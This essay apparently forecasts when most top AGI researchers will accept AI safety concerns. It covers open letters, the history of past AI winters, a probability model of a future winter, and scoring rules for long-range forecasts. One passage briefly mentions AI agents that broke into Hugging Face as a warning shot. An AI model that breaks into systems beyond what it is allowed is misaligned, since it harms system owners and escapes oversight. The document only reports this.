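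Researchers who didn't sign could push the figure back up. Some probably never saw the letter, and others may distrust the US government or think the request too timid. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher now at a nonprofit, who wants the companies to "just slow down" and thinks they exaggerate how much they depend on one another. The signatures are therefore compatible with the survey-based estimate of around 30%, but also with 20% or 50%.

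### What kind of change was it?

If the July letter had started a preference cascade, the signatures should have kept multiplying, because each public name makes it safer for the next person to sign. The organisers published 1,171 names on 28 July, and the total reached 1,324 by 2 August. Clark's count was 1,337, only 13 more. This growth of 14% suggests that most people willing to sign had done so before publication. A cascade might have happened earlier, while the organisers were collecting names privately, but outsiders couldn't have seen it.

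Some direct evidence suggests that company staff had been holding back. In video interviews collected by the nonprofit Palisade Research and described in the same Reuters report, current and former employees said that AI companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Schulman wrote that he signed partly because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Both remarks fit Kuran's theory. But the safety researchers who spoke most forcefully in September had been speaking out for years, so they had not been hiding their views.

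The size of the audience changed most. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, about 16 times as many as Leike's. Lichtenberg attributes this partly to public anger about data centres, which by then had turned many Americans against the industry. That anger has no bearing on whether researchers accept the concerns. In October, Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reported as news a decision Soares had made a decade earlier.

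A larger audience for the most worried people can give a false idea of what the typical expert thinks. Insider.gr reports that in late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Their median answer was 0.3% by 2030. Christiano's September estimate of 15% over roughly the same period is 50 times as high. He was estimating a different event, and the experts answered before the July incidents, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

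In 2023, then, Hinton, Bengio and the many researchers who brought their timelines forward seem to have responded to evidence in the ordinary way, and there seems to have been a modest preference cascade among company leaders. In 2026 the change was mainly in whose views were heard. Altman, and perhaps Coxon and Pachocki, also seem to have responded to new evidence, and an unknown number of company employees said publicly what they had kept to themselves. Nobody has shown that academics changed their minds. But if the July incidents were Shah's warning shot, his model allows until 2036 for concern to spread, and only five months had passed by December 2026.

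## What did past AI winters do, and what would another one change?

The participant in Ought's 2020 thread who thought a preference cascade might come soon also expected that if most top researchers still didn't accept safety concerns by 2050, the reason would be another AI winter. An AI winter is a period of several years in which AI funding and interest fall sharply after disappointed expectations. The participant spent 25 minutes on the forecast and gave no argument for this part, but the idea is plausible. Shah expected a warning shot to start the shift in opinion, and AI that has stopped improving might never produce one.

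### Machine translation and the Lighthill report

In the 1950s and early 1960s, US defence and intelligence agencies paid for research on machine translation, mainly to read Russian science. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories to advise the agencies. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text or was about to. The committee also doubted that the government needed machine translation. Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996) notes that the committee found no vacant posts for government translators, although more than 500 were registered in Washington.

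The committee's chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* put government spending at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks only $12-13 million of this went to American machine translation research. In his account, the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* soon afterwards that only a few American institutions still had projects. But Hutchins warns against exaggerating the report's effect. Harvard's project had already ended in 1964 and Georgetown's had received no money after 1963, while the University of Texas project continued until 1975.

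Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey, with comments from other researchers. Lighthill approved of work on automating particular tasks and on computer models of the brain. He was much less impressed by the research meant to connect the two, which was largely robot building. He argued that the case for AI as a single field depended on this connecting research. According to an archivist's introduction to the report, British academics and the council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

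It is unclear how independent Lighthill was. The introduction says the council wanted an unbiased view, while the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) notes that he received quite a strong steer about what to find. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh writes that the council wanted to justify withdrawing money from a particular laboratory in Edinburgh.

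Many histories also cite cuts by the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, later DARPA, and call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. In 1973 Congress barred it from funding work without a direct military purpose. Haigh attributes this restriction to Vietnam-era worries about military influence over universities, so it is weak evidence that anyone was disappointed with AI.

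Haigh also disputes that there was a winter. The main American membership group for AI researchers, SIGART, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in English-language books also rose through the decade. Haigh suspects that the famous laboratories suffered most and that their members later wrote the memoirs, which could explain why the period is remembered as a winter.

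Society membership measures interest rather than funding, and joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory. But a winter requires interest to fall too, and in the United States it evidently didn't. Britain is a better example of a winter in the 1970s.

### The collapse of expert systems

Historians agree that an AI winter began in the late 1980s, after a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from interviews with specialists. The best-known one, XCON, began with 480 rules for configuring computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). The company claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, cites typical estimates of about $1 billion of investment in expert systems in 1985.

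*How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Haigh, Communications of the ACM) describes a 1984 conference panel at which Drew McDermott of Yale imagined the worst case. The military's self-driving vehicles would fail, every start-up would collapse, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects to avoid being associated with AI. McDermott called this unlikely, but much of it happened. DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted its computing money towards high-performance numerical work. Companies found that systems meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this. Specialised workstations for running Lisp, AI's main programming language, lost out to cheaper general-purpose machines.

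Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell to its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. But universities kept teaching AI, and in South Korea AI funding and publications rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

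Accounts differ more on when the winter ended. Senator dates it from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, perhaps eight years, while Haigh calls it a two-decade slump. The shorter period fits the fall in commercial enthusiasm, and the longer one fits the time the field took to recover its size and reputation. Researchers' opinions probably depend more on the field's reputation than on commercial enthusiasm.

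### How a winter could affect opinion on safety

Another winter would most directly reduce the number of warning shots, because companies with less money would train fewer powerful systems and fewer researchers would see alarming behaviour. In the 2020 thread, Shah dismissed the usual rules of thumb against AI catastrophe because he expected warning shots to negate many of them. A winter would make those rules of thumb more persuasive, since it would again seem reasonable to say that current systems are stupid and the danger is far off.

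Warning shots wouldn't stop altogether, though. The agents that broke into Hugging Face already exist, and companies could keep using such systems after investors lost interest. Technical progress also continued through the last winter. Bell Labs' neural networks were reading bank cheques by 1996, and consumer software could transcribe continuous speech by the end of the decade. Many who did this work avoided calling it AI, so other researchers might have seen a failure as a software fault rather than a warning about AI.

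Safety research would also lose money and attention. Haigh writes that AI grants became harder to get in the last winter, which reduced opportunities for graduate students and postdocs. Safety research today depends heavily on AI companies and on donors with technology fortunes, so its funding could fall at the same time as other AI funding. The effective altruism movement has funded much of the field. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post on the movement's forum, predicts a financial wreck orders of magnitude larger than the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That is only a prediction, but the movement has already lost one major donor, FTX's founder, who had promised large sums to causes that included AI safety.

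Attention matters because a lack of understanding is probably the main obstacle to a majority of top researchers accepting safety concerns. In a winter, fewer people would ask prominent researchers about safety, and those who had put off spending an hour reading the arguments would have little reason to start. Researchers who already knew the arguments wouldn't forget them, so understanding would probably stagnate rather than collapse.

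Another AI winter could even make safety concerns easier to accept, since superintelligence would seem further away. A larger share of the researchers who understand the concerns could then agree with them, but the number who understand them could grow more slowly.

A winter would also change who counts as a top AGI-related researcher. As far as Haigh can tell, most established academics stayed in AI during the last winter. But the researchers who later revived the field were largely outside its mainstream. Geoffrey Hinton worked in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, and Yann LeCun at Bell Labs and then New York University. Their community had its own conference, now called NeurIPS. In 2011, the organisers of Europe's main AI conference invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee, but few were interested.

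If many researchers again renamed their work, they could drop out of the denominator of Shah's fraction. Suppose 360 of 1,200 AGI-related researchers, or 30%, accept the concerns. If a winter then led 60 of those 360 and 600 of the other 840 to move to work that nobody would call AGI-related, the fraction would rise to 300/540, or 56%. Shah's broad reading of "AGI-related" makes an effect this large unlikely, but a smaller one is plausible because people who still expect AGI have more reason to keep working on it.

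Another winter could instead lower the share of researchers who accept safety concerns. If safety-minded researchers joined the field because they expected AGI soon, they might be the first to leave once it seemed distant. Nobody has good data on whether they or their colleagues would be more likely to stay.

### Distrust of large claims

Researchers' own words are good evidence that winters leave lasting distrust. Hutchins recalls that for years after the 1966 report an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful". In 1984, a conference of computational linguists held a panel on whether the same thing could happen again. In *Between the Booms*, Haigh quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks complaining that nobody talked about replicating all of human intelligence any more, and that the field had retreated into specialised problems. Haigh thinks the stigma helps explain why researchers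 preferred to call neural networks "machine learning" until recently.

Some researchers have concluded from past AI winters that they shouldn't exaggerate. Cummins's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* quotes LeCun blaming past winters on people who "claimed things they couldn't deliver", and Senator says the most obvious lesson of the expert systems bust is to be careful about claims. A researcher who has learned this lesson will probably be suspicious of anyone who says that superintelligence is coming, whether they are selling it or warning about it.

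It is harder to show that past winters made researchers sceptical about safety. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio all lived through the same winter and spent years on a method that most of their colleagues had written off. LeCun is the best-known sceptic, but Hinton and Bengio became two of the best-known people warning of the danger. Their shared experience could lead someone to distrust hype, or to conclude that a whole field can be wrong about what machines will be able to do.

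A new winter would damage the safety community's reputation more than the old ones did, because many of its members have publicly predicted AGI within a few years. The forum post suggests that a burst bubble could make the story of imminent AGI less credible. A commenter on the post agreed that there would be some harm but thought the author far too confident. They disagreed partly about a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The commenter pointed out that many of the 76% could still put the chance at 10% or more, which would be enough to justify work on safety.

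Shah's test doesn't mention dates, so a researcher could decide after a winter that safety advocates were wrong about the timing and still accept their concerns. But people who decide that a group exaggerates seldom judge its claims separately, and those who had never read the arguments would have an easy excuse not to read them.

### Would a winter explain a missing majority?

A simple model shows how much a winter might matter. Suppose the chance of first reaching a majority is 6% in each of the 24 years from 2026 to 2050, except in winter years, when it is 1%. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance of one eight-year winter in that period. These numbers are illustrative, but 6% a year gives a 46% chance within ten years, close to the 43% from Laplace's rule when the count starts in 2014.

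The chance that no majority forms by 2050 is then

without a winter: 0.94^24 = 23%

with a winter: 0.94^16 × 0.99^8 = 34%

The chance that a majority accepts safety concerns is therefore 77% without a winter, 66% with one and 74% overall. An eight-year winter lowers the chance by only 11 percentage points because it leaves 16 ordinary years.

If 2050 arrives without a majority, Bayes' rule gives the probability that there was a winter:

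(0.3 × 0.34) / (0.3 × 0.34 + 0.7 × 0.23) = 39%

This is higher than the original 30%, but most futures without a majority still contain no winter. The 2020 forecaster also made the stronger claim that a winter would be the reason for the lack of a majority. Of all winter futures, 34% end without a majority, but about 23% would have ended that way even without the winter. A winter is the reason in only 13% of all futures without a majority.

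The forecaster could still be right under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Majority by 2050 | If none, chance there was a winter | If none, chance the winter made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 74% | 39% | 13% |
| 50% chance of a winter | 72% | 60% | 20% |
| Winter lasts 20 years | 65% | 55% | 35% |
| 15% yearly chance of a majority outside winter | 97% | 59% | 42% |
| 20-year winter and 15% yearly chance | 86% | 90% | 86% |

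Historians' disputes about past AI winters affect the forecast. Assuming a constant rate, two winters in the 70 years since the Dartmouth conference suggest a 50% chance of another starting by 2050, while one winter suggests 29%. Haigh's view that the 1970s had no winter therefore supports the model's 30%. But his view that the later winter lasted two decades supports a much longer winter than the model's eight years, and a 20-year winter would have to begin by about 2030 to end by 2050.

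Only the last row makes a winter the main explanation. It requires a majority to be very likely in ordinary years and almost impossible for most of the period once a winter begins. The forecaster probably had something like this in mind, since someone who thinks a preference cascade is close, or that a majority may already exist, should expect a majority soon unless something stops it.

The model probably overstates the importance of a winter, because it assumes that a majority would eventually form if AI kept progressing. A majority might never form for reasons unrelated to funding, such as informed disagreement. If there is a 25% chance of this, the lack of a majority in 2050 raises the probability that a winter has occurred only from 30% to 34%.

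### Is another winter likely?

The present boom is far larger than the one in expert systems. Senator cites the Stanford AI Index's figure of more than $252 billion for corporate investment in AI in 2024, around 85 times the 1985 estimate after adjusting for inflation. According to the same index, 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function. But Senator also cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. These figures are old for a field that moves so fast, and a failed pilot doesn't show that the technology is useless, since the company may have chosen the wrong task for it.

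Research has also concentrated on one technique, large language models. Senator counted the papers with that term in the title at a leading AI conference and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Expert systems never dominated the same conference to this extent. If language models disappointed people, many researchers would be affected at once.

Senator describes three ways for a boom to end. In the first, disillusionment leads to a winter, as it did with expert systems. In the second, which he calls realism, the boom fades slowly as people learn what the technology can and can't do. In the third, an "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and changes the world, as the internet eventually did. He thinks a gradual return to realism is most likely, but doesn't rule out AGI.

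The crash in internet share prices in 2000 didn't persuade engineers that the technology had failed. A similar crash in AI could bankrupt companies and cut research budgets while people kept using the systems every day. Researchers would have less money but no reason to think AI was weak. Their opinion of the technology would change only if the systems also disappointed the people who use them.

There was little sign of that in late 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so public investors were still willing to fund the boom, and OpenAI had just released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that would have been hard to imagine two years earlier. But investors were also enthusiastic in 1985, and a company that raises money on the promise of rapid growth can get into trouble even if its products are good. A fall in customer spending on AI would be a better early sign of a winter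 than a fall in share prices.

A crash before 2030 seems quite possible, but a full winter by then seems much less likely. The 30% chance of a winter by 2050 looks reasonable for now, with more of that probability in the 2030s and 2040s, when progress could stall after companies have spent far more.

### Winter or slowdown?

Investment could also fall because governments or companies deliberately slow AI down for safety, as Dario Amodei and others proposed in 2026. Spending might follow the same path as in a winter, but the cause would be fear that AI can do too much, rather than disappointment that it can do less than expected.

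A slowdown would therefore probably make a majority more likely. Researchers would have to explain why they were waiting, their employers would need more safety work, and researchers who hadn't read the arguments would have a reason to read them. If the yearly chance in the model rose to 10% for eight years instead of falling to 1%, the probability of a majority by 2050 would be 84%. But a slowdown imposed by politicians could provoke researchers who think it a mistake, and then the yearly chance might not rise at all.

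The two could also happen together. Senator fears that companies racing one another will deploy AI carelessly and cause a disaster, which would bring heavy regulation and dry up research funding. Spending would then fall as in a winter, but the disaster could be the warning shot that Shah expected. A forecaster who saw AI budgets collapse would have to find out why before raising or lowering the estimated chance of a majority.

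## How can such a forecast be scored?

Ought had to pay its winners in 2020, long before anyone could know when a majority would accept safety concerns, so it scored entrants on how closely they predicted Shah's revised forecast. Scoring a forecast against what actually happens is harder, because the majority may not form for decades and nobody is conducting the interviews that would detect it.

### What the 2020 contest rewarded

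Ought used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If Shah's final forecast gives a period the probability s and an entrant's gives it e, the natural version of the formula is

D = Σ s × ln(s/e)

where Σ means adding up over all the periods. D is zero when the two forecasts are identical, and it grows quickly if the entrant gives almost no probability to something that Shah thinks quite possible. The first row of this table contains Shah's final forecast, the second his prior, and the other two belong to imaginary entrants.

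| Forecast | Majority already exists | Forms later, by 2100 | After 2100 or never | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah's final forecast | 3% | 57% | 40% | 0 |
| Copy of Shah's prior | 0.1% | 64.9% | 35% | 0.081 |
| Cautious entrant | 5% | 60% | 35% | 0.009 |
| Bold entrant | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0.93 |

The copied prior does worse than the cautious entrant mainly because it has 0.1% where Shah ended up with 3%. The bold entrant finishes last by a wide margin. It would have done so even if interviews in 2020 had found a majority, because the contest scored how well entrants predicted Shah's final forecast, not how well they predicted what would happen. Entrants could also post their own beliefs, but Ought didn't score them.

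This suited Ought, which wanted to find out whether other people could do some of Shah's thinking for him. Its idea was that Shah would study the arguments in depth one time in ten, and the other nine times would skim them and adopt the predicted forecast as his own.

The $200 prize went only to the closest entry, which weakened the incentive to be accurate. One entrant admitted to maximising the chance of coming first rather than expected accuracy. When second place pays nothing, an entrant can gain by avoiding a range that many others have chosen, even if they are probably right. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy was to wait, read everyone else's entries and then choose a forecast just to one side of a rival's. Entrants could also argue in the comments for the change they had predicted.

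A second $200 prize rewarded the arguments. Shah rated each comment from 0 to 5 by how much its reasoning had changed his thinking, and Ought then drew a winner at random, with each comment's chance proportional to its rating. If the ratings had added up to 40, a comment rated 5 would have had a 12.5% chance, worth $25 on average. The lottery gave people a reason to post modest points that would never have won outright. But it could also reward persuasive mistakes, since the ratings measured how much Shah changed his mind, not whether he was right to change it.

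### Rules that reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster receives points equal to the probability they gave to the outcome that occurs. This rule encourages exaggeration. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points for saying 60%, but 0.6 for saying 100%. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule strictly proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting exactly what they believe.

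The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed such a rule in 1950. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits him as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play". In 1956 John McCarthy, who organised the Dartmouth conference that year, gave the first clear statement of the general idea.

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, counting the outcome that occurred as 1 and all others as 0. Lower is better. For a yes-or-no question many people count only one of the two squared errors, which halves the score. In that version, someone who believes the chance is q but reports p expects a penalty of

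q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if p equals q, so the forecaster does best by reporting the probability they believe.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. It is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative for everyone else, so higher is better. If Shah's final forecast is correct, the contest's D is how much lower an entrant's forecast will score than his, on average.

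The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence severely. If interviews in 2020 had found a majority, the 0.1% in Shah's prior would have scored −6.91 and the 3% in his final forecast −3.51. The one-sided Brier penalties would have been almost the same, at 0.998 and 0.941.

If we divide the future into three periods, Shah's prior gives them 35%, 30% and 35%. We can score it by comparing it with an uninformed forecast that gives each period a third.

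| When a majority forms | Shah's log score | Log score of equal thirds | Shah's Brier score | Brier score of equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | −1.05 | −1.10 | 0.635 | 0.667 |
| 2041 to 2100 | −1.20 | −1.10 | 0.735 | 0.667 |
| Later or never | −1.05 | −1.10 | 0.635 | 0.667 |

Shah's prior barely differs in this table from a forecast of one third for each outcome. Even if his probabilities were exactly right, he would beat that forecast by only 0.0025 on average, and it would take about 3,000 independent questions of this kind to clearly distinguish his advantage from luck.

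Scoring over coarse periods ignores most of what Shah predicted. A rival forecaster could also give 35% to the years up to 2040 but put 15% on the last five of them, where a smooth curve fitted to Shah's numbers puts about 7%. If a majority formed in 2038, the two forecasts would tie on the three-period score, but the rival's would score 0.73 better with five-year periods.

Finer periods create a different problem, because the logarithmic score gives no credit for a near miss. If one person is certain of 2035, another is certain of 2075 and the majority forms in 2040, both get the worst possible score. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does give credit for coming close. If F(t) is the probability that the forecast gives to a majority by time t, then

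CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

where H(t) is 0 before the majority forms and 1 afterwards. This amounts to asking "Has it happened yet?" at every moment and adding up the one-sided Brier scores. The result is in years, and for a forecast of a single certain date it is just the size of the error, so the two forecasters are off by 5 and 35 years. "Never" has no date, so the scorer needs a cutoff such as 2100 and has to treat everything later as the same outcome.

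The three rules can rank the same two forecasts differently, even though all of them reward honest forecasting. In this comparison, a majority forms at the end of 2040, and both forecasts spread their probability evenly within each period.

| Forecast | By 2040 | 2041 to 2100 | Later or never | Log score | Brier score | CRPS in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah's prior | 35% | 30% | 35% | −1.05 | 0.635 | 16.3 |
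| A rival | 36% | 64% | 0% | −1.02 | 0.819 | 9.1 |

The rival has a slightly better logarithmic score because it gave the actual outcome slightly more probability, and that score counts nothing else. Shah's prior has the better Brier score because the rival put so much probability on a single wrong period. The rival has a much better CRPS because that wrong period begins right after the correct one. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. An organiser therefore has to choose a rule before seeing the results. The CRPS suits a question about dates well, because a forecast that misses by two years deserves more credit than one that misses by forty.

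### Scoring while nothing has happened

A forecast can be scored before 2100, even if no majority has formed yet. Medical researchers have similar data, which they call right-censored, when a study ends while some of its patients are still alive. Until the threshold is met, a forecast's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the threshold still being unmet. A forecaster who gave a 65% chance to a majority by 2022, as Jacob Pfau did before correcting his mistake, scores ln(0.35) = −1.05 if none had formed by then, compared with −0.01 for one who gave it a 1% chance.

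The same method gives interim scores for several of the 2020 forecasts. These scores assume that no majority had formed by 2026, which the surveys suggest but can't prove.

| Forecast as of 2020 | Probability of no majority by 2026 | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, counting from 1956 | 92% | −0.09 |
| Curve fitted to Shah's prior | 90% | −0.10 |
| Constant yearly chance with the same median | 86% | −0.15 |
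| Laplace's rule, counting from 2014 | 54% | −0.62 |

These differences are weak evidence. Six years without a majority favour Shah's prior over the optimistic version of Laplace's rule by 90 to 54, or about 1.7 to 1, and barely separate the first three forecasts. An interim score covers only the years already past, so someone who was certain in 2020 that the majority would form in 2027 has a perfect score so far, as does someone who was certain it never would.

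*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that this form of the logarithmic score is proper and shows that several popular alternatives, including an early adaptation of the CRPS, are not. That adaptation stops adding penalties at the cutoff if the event hasn't happened by then, but keeps adding them after the cutoff if it has. Forecasters can therefore improve their scores by claiming the event is certain to happen by the cutoff, even when they doubt it. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by cutting off the forecast and the outcome at the same date before comparing them.

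Both proofs assume that the cutoff is unrelated to when the event happens, apart from whatever the forecasters already know. An organiser who runs a survey only when opinion seems to be moving would break this assumption, so the survey dates should be fixed in advance. If surveys take place every two years, nobody will learn exactly when a majority formed. If the 2030 survey finds no majority and the 2032 survey finds one, a forecast's score can be the logarithm of the probability it gave to the two years in between.

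Forecasting sites have a related problem with questions that can end early. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) examines a Brier score that is multiplied by the share of a question's lifetime during which a person was forecasting. If a 100-day question ends after ten days, anyone who was forecasting for those ten days is treated as having covered the question's whole lifetime. Suppose a forecaster plans to take part only for the first ten days, thinks there is a 10% chance that the event will happen in that time, and is sure that it won't happen later. The forecaster's score has ten times as much weight if the event happens early as it does otherwise, so the best report is 53%, not 10%. Scoring Shah's question this way would encourage the same distortion, because the question can end before the final deadline only with a "yes".

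### How could anyone find out the answer?

The simplest method is to name a survey question in advance and use its result. But the choice of question could decide the outcome. If Ought had chosen "Should society give AI safety research more priority?", there would already have been a majority in 2020. If it had chosen whether researchers have heard of instrumental convergence, there would have been no majority even in 2025, when Severin Field's survey found that 21% had. Forecasters would also have to predict the survey's sample and wording. Over decades, the survey may lose its funding or its questions may change.

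An interview study would stay closer to what Shah had in mind, and a random sample of a few hundred of his 2,000 researchers would be enough. But many of them might refuse, especially if their employers forbid them to discuss such things, and somebody has to judge whether each explanation of the concerns is good enough. If 85% of those who understand the concerns agree with them, a lenient judge who passes 60% of researchers on understanding will find that 51% both understand and agree, which is a majority, while a strict judge who passes 45% will find only 38%.

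A standing panel is easier to run. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has used its own expert panel this way, asking about the chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. Somebody can count the votes without having to settle what AGI is. An equivalent for Shah's question might ask when most panellists will agree that a majority of top researchers accept the concerns. However, the organisers choose the panel, its membership will change over the decades, and the panellists may be no better informed about their colleagues than the participants in Ought's thread were. If they judge by open letters and interviews, they could easily mistake a preference cascade for a change of belief.

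Prediction markets have tried using AI systems as judges. Manifold's market on a related question, *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities*, gave a 35% chance of such a consensus. Its creator plans to settle it mainly by asking three leading AI systems whether at least 90% of leading AI developers have agreed on a clear safety plan, then checking the answers against experts' discussions. This costs almost nothing, but the systems can report only the statements by researchers that they can find, and they may all make the same mistakes.

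### Scoring without an answer

Some methods can score forecasts without a known answer. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters split into two groups, and each person's score depends on how closely they predict the median forecast of the other group. If everyone expects the other group to look for the truth, each person's best guess at that median is their own best estimate of the truth.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) on 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021, they forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Some competed for a bonus based on the actual outcomes, others competed for a bonus based on how close they came to the forecasts of a panel with excellent records, and a control group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, where lower numbers mean smaller errors,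 the median score was −0.53 for those scored on outcomes, −0.52 for those scored on the panel's forecasts and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than scoring on outcomes.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method works on questions about the distant future. All ten quantities became known within a month, so the participants had plenty of recent data and could expect the panel to use it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that the experiment was closer to proxy scoring, in which people predict a trusted stand-in for the truth, than to forecasters scoring one another.

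Karger and colleagues list four ways in which the method can fail. Forecasters may copy a bias they expect in the other group, ignore good information they think the others lack, settle for a lazy guess that everyone will find obvious, or collude with a friend in the other group. They suggest large teams as a remedy for the second problem, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%.

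The biggest danger for Shah's question is that forecasters would copy a shared bias. The people most interested in forecasting it know one another, read the same forums and may all misjudge researchers outside their circle in the same way. Reciprocal scoring would reward each of them for predicting the shared error. Ought's contest was even more vulnerable to this, because its target was one person's opinion. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends using reciprocal scores to supplement ordinary accuracy scores, and extends them to judgements such as how insightful an explanation is. This extension would improve on Ought's second prize, because many readers would then decide which arguments were useful.

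The Bayesian truth serum addresses a different difficulty, which is that researchers may not answer a survey honestly. The psychologist Drazen Prelec published it in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and also predict what share of people will give each answer. The main part of their score is

ln(actual share giving your answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. The method therefore rewards answers that are more common than people collectively predicted. If 30% of researchers say superintelligence should wait and the average prediction was 20%, each of them earns ln(1.5) = 0.41. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The idea rests on a regularity in how people reason, since those who hold a view tend to think it more common than others do. An honest respondent should therefore usually expect their own view to be underestimated.

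*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method on lists of brand names and scientific terms, a third of which were invented. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful. A survey of AI researchers could similarly include a few invented safety concepts alongside real ones such as instrumental convergence. But this would test only recognition, and the theory assumes that respondents start from similar beliefs about the population. Small payments are also unlikely to influence the industry's best-paid researchers. The method can make survey answers more honest, but it can't determine whether those answers meet Shah's tests.

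### A version that could be settled

Of these methods, only an interview study directly measures what Shah asked about, so a usable version of his question should be based on one. It might read: "A study will interview top AGI-related researchers every two years from 2028. What will be the first round in which at least half of them both understand the main safety concerns and agree that superintelligent AGI should not be built until those concerns are solved?" The organisers would publish the following rules before the first round.

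| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Population | The 1,000 academics most cited for AI papers of the past five years, and 1,000 senior company researchers from a list that an independent committee compiles |
| Relevance to AGI | The committee decides from each person's published work and job, using a broad definition, before anyone contacts them |
| Sample | 600 people drawn at random from those who do AGI-related work |
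| Understanding | Each person explains in their own words why a very capable AI system might act against its designers' wishes. Two judges who don't know the person's name or other answers check for all three of Shah's 2020 concerns, and a third settles disagreements |
| Agreement | "Is there at least one such problem that is still unsolved, and that should be solved before anyone completes the final training run of a superintelligent AI system?" "Don't know" counts as "no" |
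| Threshold | An estimate of 50% or more in two rounds running, dated to the first of them |
| Dates | Seven rounds from 2028 to 2040, and another in 2042 only to confirm the last. Anything later counts as "after 2040 or never" |
| Non-response | The organisers pursue a random 100 of those who didn't reply and apply the result to all of them. A round is void if fewer than 60 of the 100 take part |

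The company list replaces Shah's salary ranking, and the five-year limit lets younger academics qualify. The question about agreement follows the reading of "build" that Shah gave in the thread. It uses "anyone" instead of "we" so that a researcher who would wait only if competitors did too can still give a clear answer. The list of concerns stays as it was in 2020 so that the rounds are comparable. Interviewers could ask about newer concerns separately.

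The two-round rule guards against chance. If the AGI-related list has 1,200 people and half of the sample replies, the estimate will typically be off by about three percentage points. A true share of 45% would then appear as a majority in about 5% of rounds. Over seven rounds, the chance of at least one false majority would be 29%. Requiring a second round to confirm the result reduces that chance to below 2%.

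Non-response could change the result more than chance. Suppose 300 of the 600 reply and 165 of those, or 55%, pass both tests. The share in the whole sample could be from 27.5%, if none of the others would pass, to 77.5%, if all would. If 75 of the 100 people the organisers pursue then take part, and 30 of the 75 pass, the estimate for non-respondents is 40% and the overall share is 47.5%, which is not a majority. Some people will still refuse, so the estimate can be biased, but much less than if the organisers had ignored everyone who didn't reply.

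A void round should leave the scores unchanged until the next valid one. Even this isn't completely safe, because companies might forbid interviews just when a dispute about safety was changing their employees' minds. The missing rounds would then be related to the event being forecast, and the proofs about interim scoring don't cover that case.

The date of the first majority would still provide only one result, which can't show much about who forecasts well. The organisers should also ask for a forecast of the share in every round and score it with the CRPS, in percentage points instead of years. Someone who is certain of 30% in 2028 would be off by 4 points if the study found 34%. Forecasters would then learn something from every round, even when the share was far below a majority.
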